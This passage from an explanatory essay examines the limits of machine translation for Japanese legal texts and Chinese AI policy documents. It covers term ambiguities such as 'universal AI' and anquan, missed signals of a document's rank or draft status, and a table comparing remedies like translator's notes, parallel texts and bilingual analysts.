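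Use of the system is growing. According to Ministry of Justice figures published in June 2026, ministries used it for 27 of the 156 laws that appeared in English in fiscal 2024, and for 54 of 123 the following year. It shortens the wait by about two months, which is small compared with the more than two years that the responsible ministries take to submit a draft.

Changing who drafts the translation seems to help more. The Ministry of Justice now uses the system to draft translations for other ministries on priority subjects. In fiscal 2025, it drafted the translations of 12 of the 15 laws that were published in English within a year. The AI Promotion Act is on the ministry's list of laws published in English that fiscal year, and its translation took less than eight months, so the software probably produced the first draft.

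It is unclear whether the Korea Legislation Research Institute uses machine translation for its own database.

### "Universal AI"

A fluent translation can mislead a reader even when no single word is wrong. A forum user who doesn't know Chinese ran an essay by China's science minister, Yin Hejun, through Google Translate. The English version contained "universal AI" twice and "general AI" once, mostly in connection with language models. The user inferred that China wanted to speed up AI as it would any other useful technology, but wasn't "particularly buying into" AGI.

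The reader sensibly looked at the context, and the inference may be right. But "universal AI" is a possible translation of 通用人工智能, which other translators render as "AGI." If the minister used that term all three times, the software translated one disputed term as two uncontroversial ones. A different program could have produced "AGI" all three times, and the same reader might have reached the opposite conclusion. Another forum member, who didn't know Chinese either, advised caution with machine translations of such texts.

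The software could not print both readings, since a translation normally gives one English phrase for each Chinese one. A user can ask a current model to list every ambiguous term, and the list would probably include *anquan*. But the user has to suspect a problem first, and in a document of 80,000 characters they could miss the few ambiguities that matter for policy among hundreds that don't.

A document's rank is even harder for machine translation to convey, because the evidence is often outside the text. CSET's *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan* opens with a note explaining that the Chinese government also uses "outline" for the longest and most authoritative versions of its plans. Without that note, a reader could reasonably go looking for the full plan. The Tony Blair Institute's *What to Expect From China's New Five-Year Plan* points out that in 2006 the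 Chinese word for "plan" changed from *jihua* to *guihua*, which signaled a move from prescription to guidance. Both words are "plan" in English, so even a perfect translation hides the change.

Sometimes a model misses evidence that is in the text. The Chinese copy of the new Five-Year Plan that Sinocism used contains a notice that the authoritative text is the one the legislature finally approves and Xinhua publishes, which suggests that the copy was a draft. Claude translated the notice as "This report shall be based on the text finally reviewed and approved," which sounds like an assurance that the copy is final. In 2021, Pekingnology's author told readers that the texts available then were only drafts.

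A model also cannot translate a document that nobody has posted, such as the two Chinese data standards that CSET could not find in December 2025.

Messingschlager argues more broadly that governments have plenty of "competence," meaning data and language skills, but lack "expertise," meaning context and judgment. For example, Western governments were late to see China's push for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, though signs of it had long appeared in Chinese sources. He doesn't test any translation software, and his claim that algorithms "flatten meaning" is too sweeping for models that can also explain a slogan when asked. But the semiconductor example supports his argument, since those governments already employed many people who could read the sources.

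### Comparing the remedies

Translators and governments have several ways to narrow these gaps, and machine translation has made some of them much cheaper.

| Remedy | Kind of gap it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translator's notes | Words with no single equivalent; misjudged rank | A specialist's time on every document |
| Parallel texts | Mistranslation | Very little with a model, but the reader needs help to use them |
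| Original terms in brackets | Words with no single equivalent | A few seconds per term, and a more cluttered page |
| Bilingual analysts | All four, for the documents they choose | Years of training, salaries and sometimes political trouble |
| Official bilingual publication | Late or missing translations; some mistranslations | Government staff, and wording that may suit the government |

CSET's translation of the April 2025 Politburo session on AI names the translator, links to the Chinese source and an archived copy, and explains in a note what a Politburo study session is. It also puts the Chinese in brackets after difficult phrases such as "autonomously controllable" (自主可控). But it doesn't do this for "safety" where Xi calls for the "safety, reliability, and controllability of AI," so a reader who doesn't already know that *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security" gets no warning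 of the ambiguity.

Parallel texts have a similar weakness. Only someone who reads Chinese can use the original text in Sinocism's document to spot Claude's mistake about the computing clusters. Other readers could ask a second model to compare the columns, which costs almost nothing and would probably catch the missing paragraph. But the second model might not catch a mistake that both models tend to make.

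Bilingual analysts can notice things that a translation alone doesn't show. *Decoding China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the American think tank FPRI, uses its author's own translations to compare the March 2026 plan with the party's recommendations from the previous October. Much of the wording is identical, so the passages worth studying are those that changed. A reader with only the March text, however well translated, couldn't tell which passages had changed. Besides salaries, Messingschlager mentions a political drawback. Critical scholars often lose access to China for their research, and Beijing imposed sanctions on MERICS, a German institute that studies the country.

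China released official English versions of the October 2025 recommendations by the day after the Chinese text came out. Many people still struggled to find them, according to Pekingnology's *In English* (2025), so the newsletter posted links. An official translation also reflects the government's choice of emphasis, as with the "thresholds" that appear only in the English version of the Chinese safety association's Paris statement.

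Translating a whole legal system carefully is expensive. Japan's Ministry of Justice has six native-speaker advisers and six coordinators, who check about 200 laws a year with the help of outside experts. Even so, the ministry reported in January 2026 that only about 11 percent of Japan's roughly 8,950 laws and regulations had an English version. Its target for fiscal 2036 is at least 25 percent.

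Now that a model can produce the first draft, translators could spend more time on notes about a document's author, rank and status. Such notes can still misstate the rank, as CSET's introduction to the Chinese scholars' draft law did.
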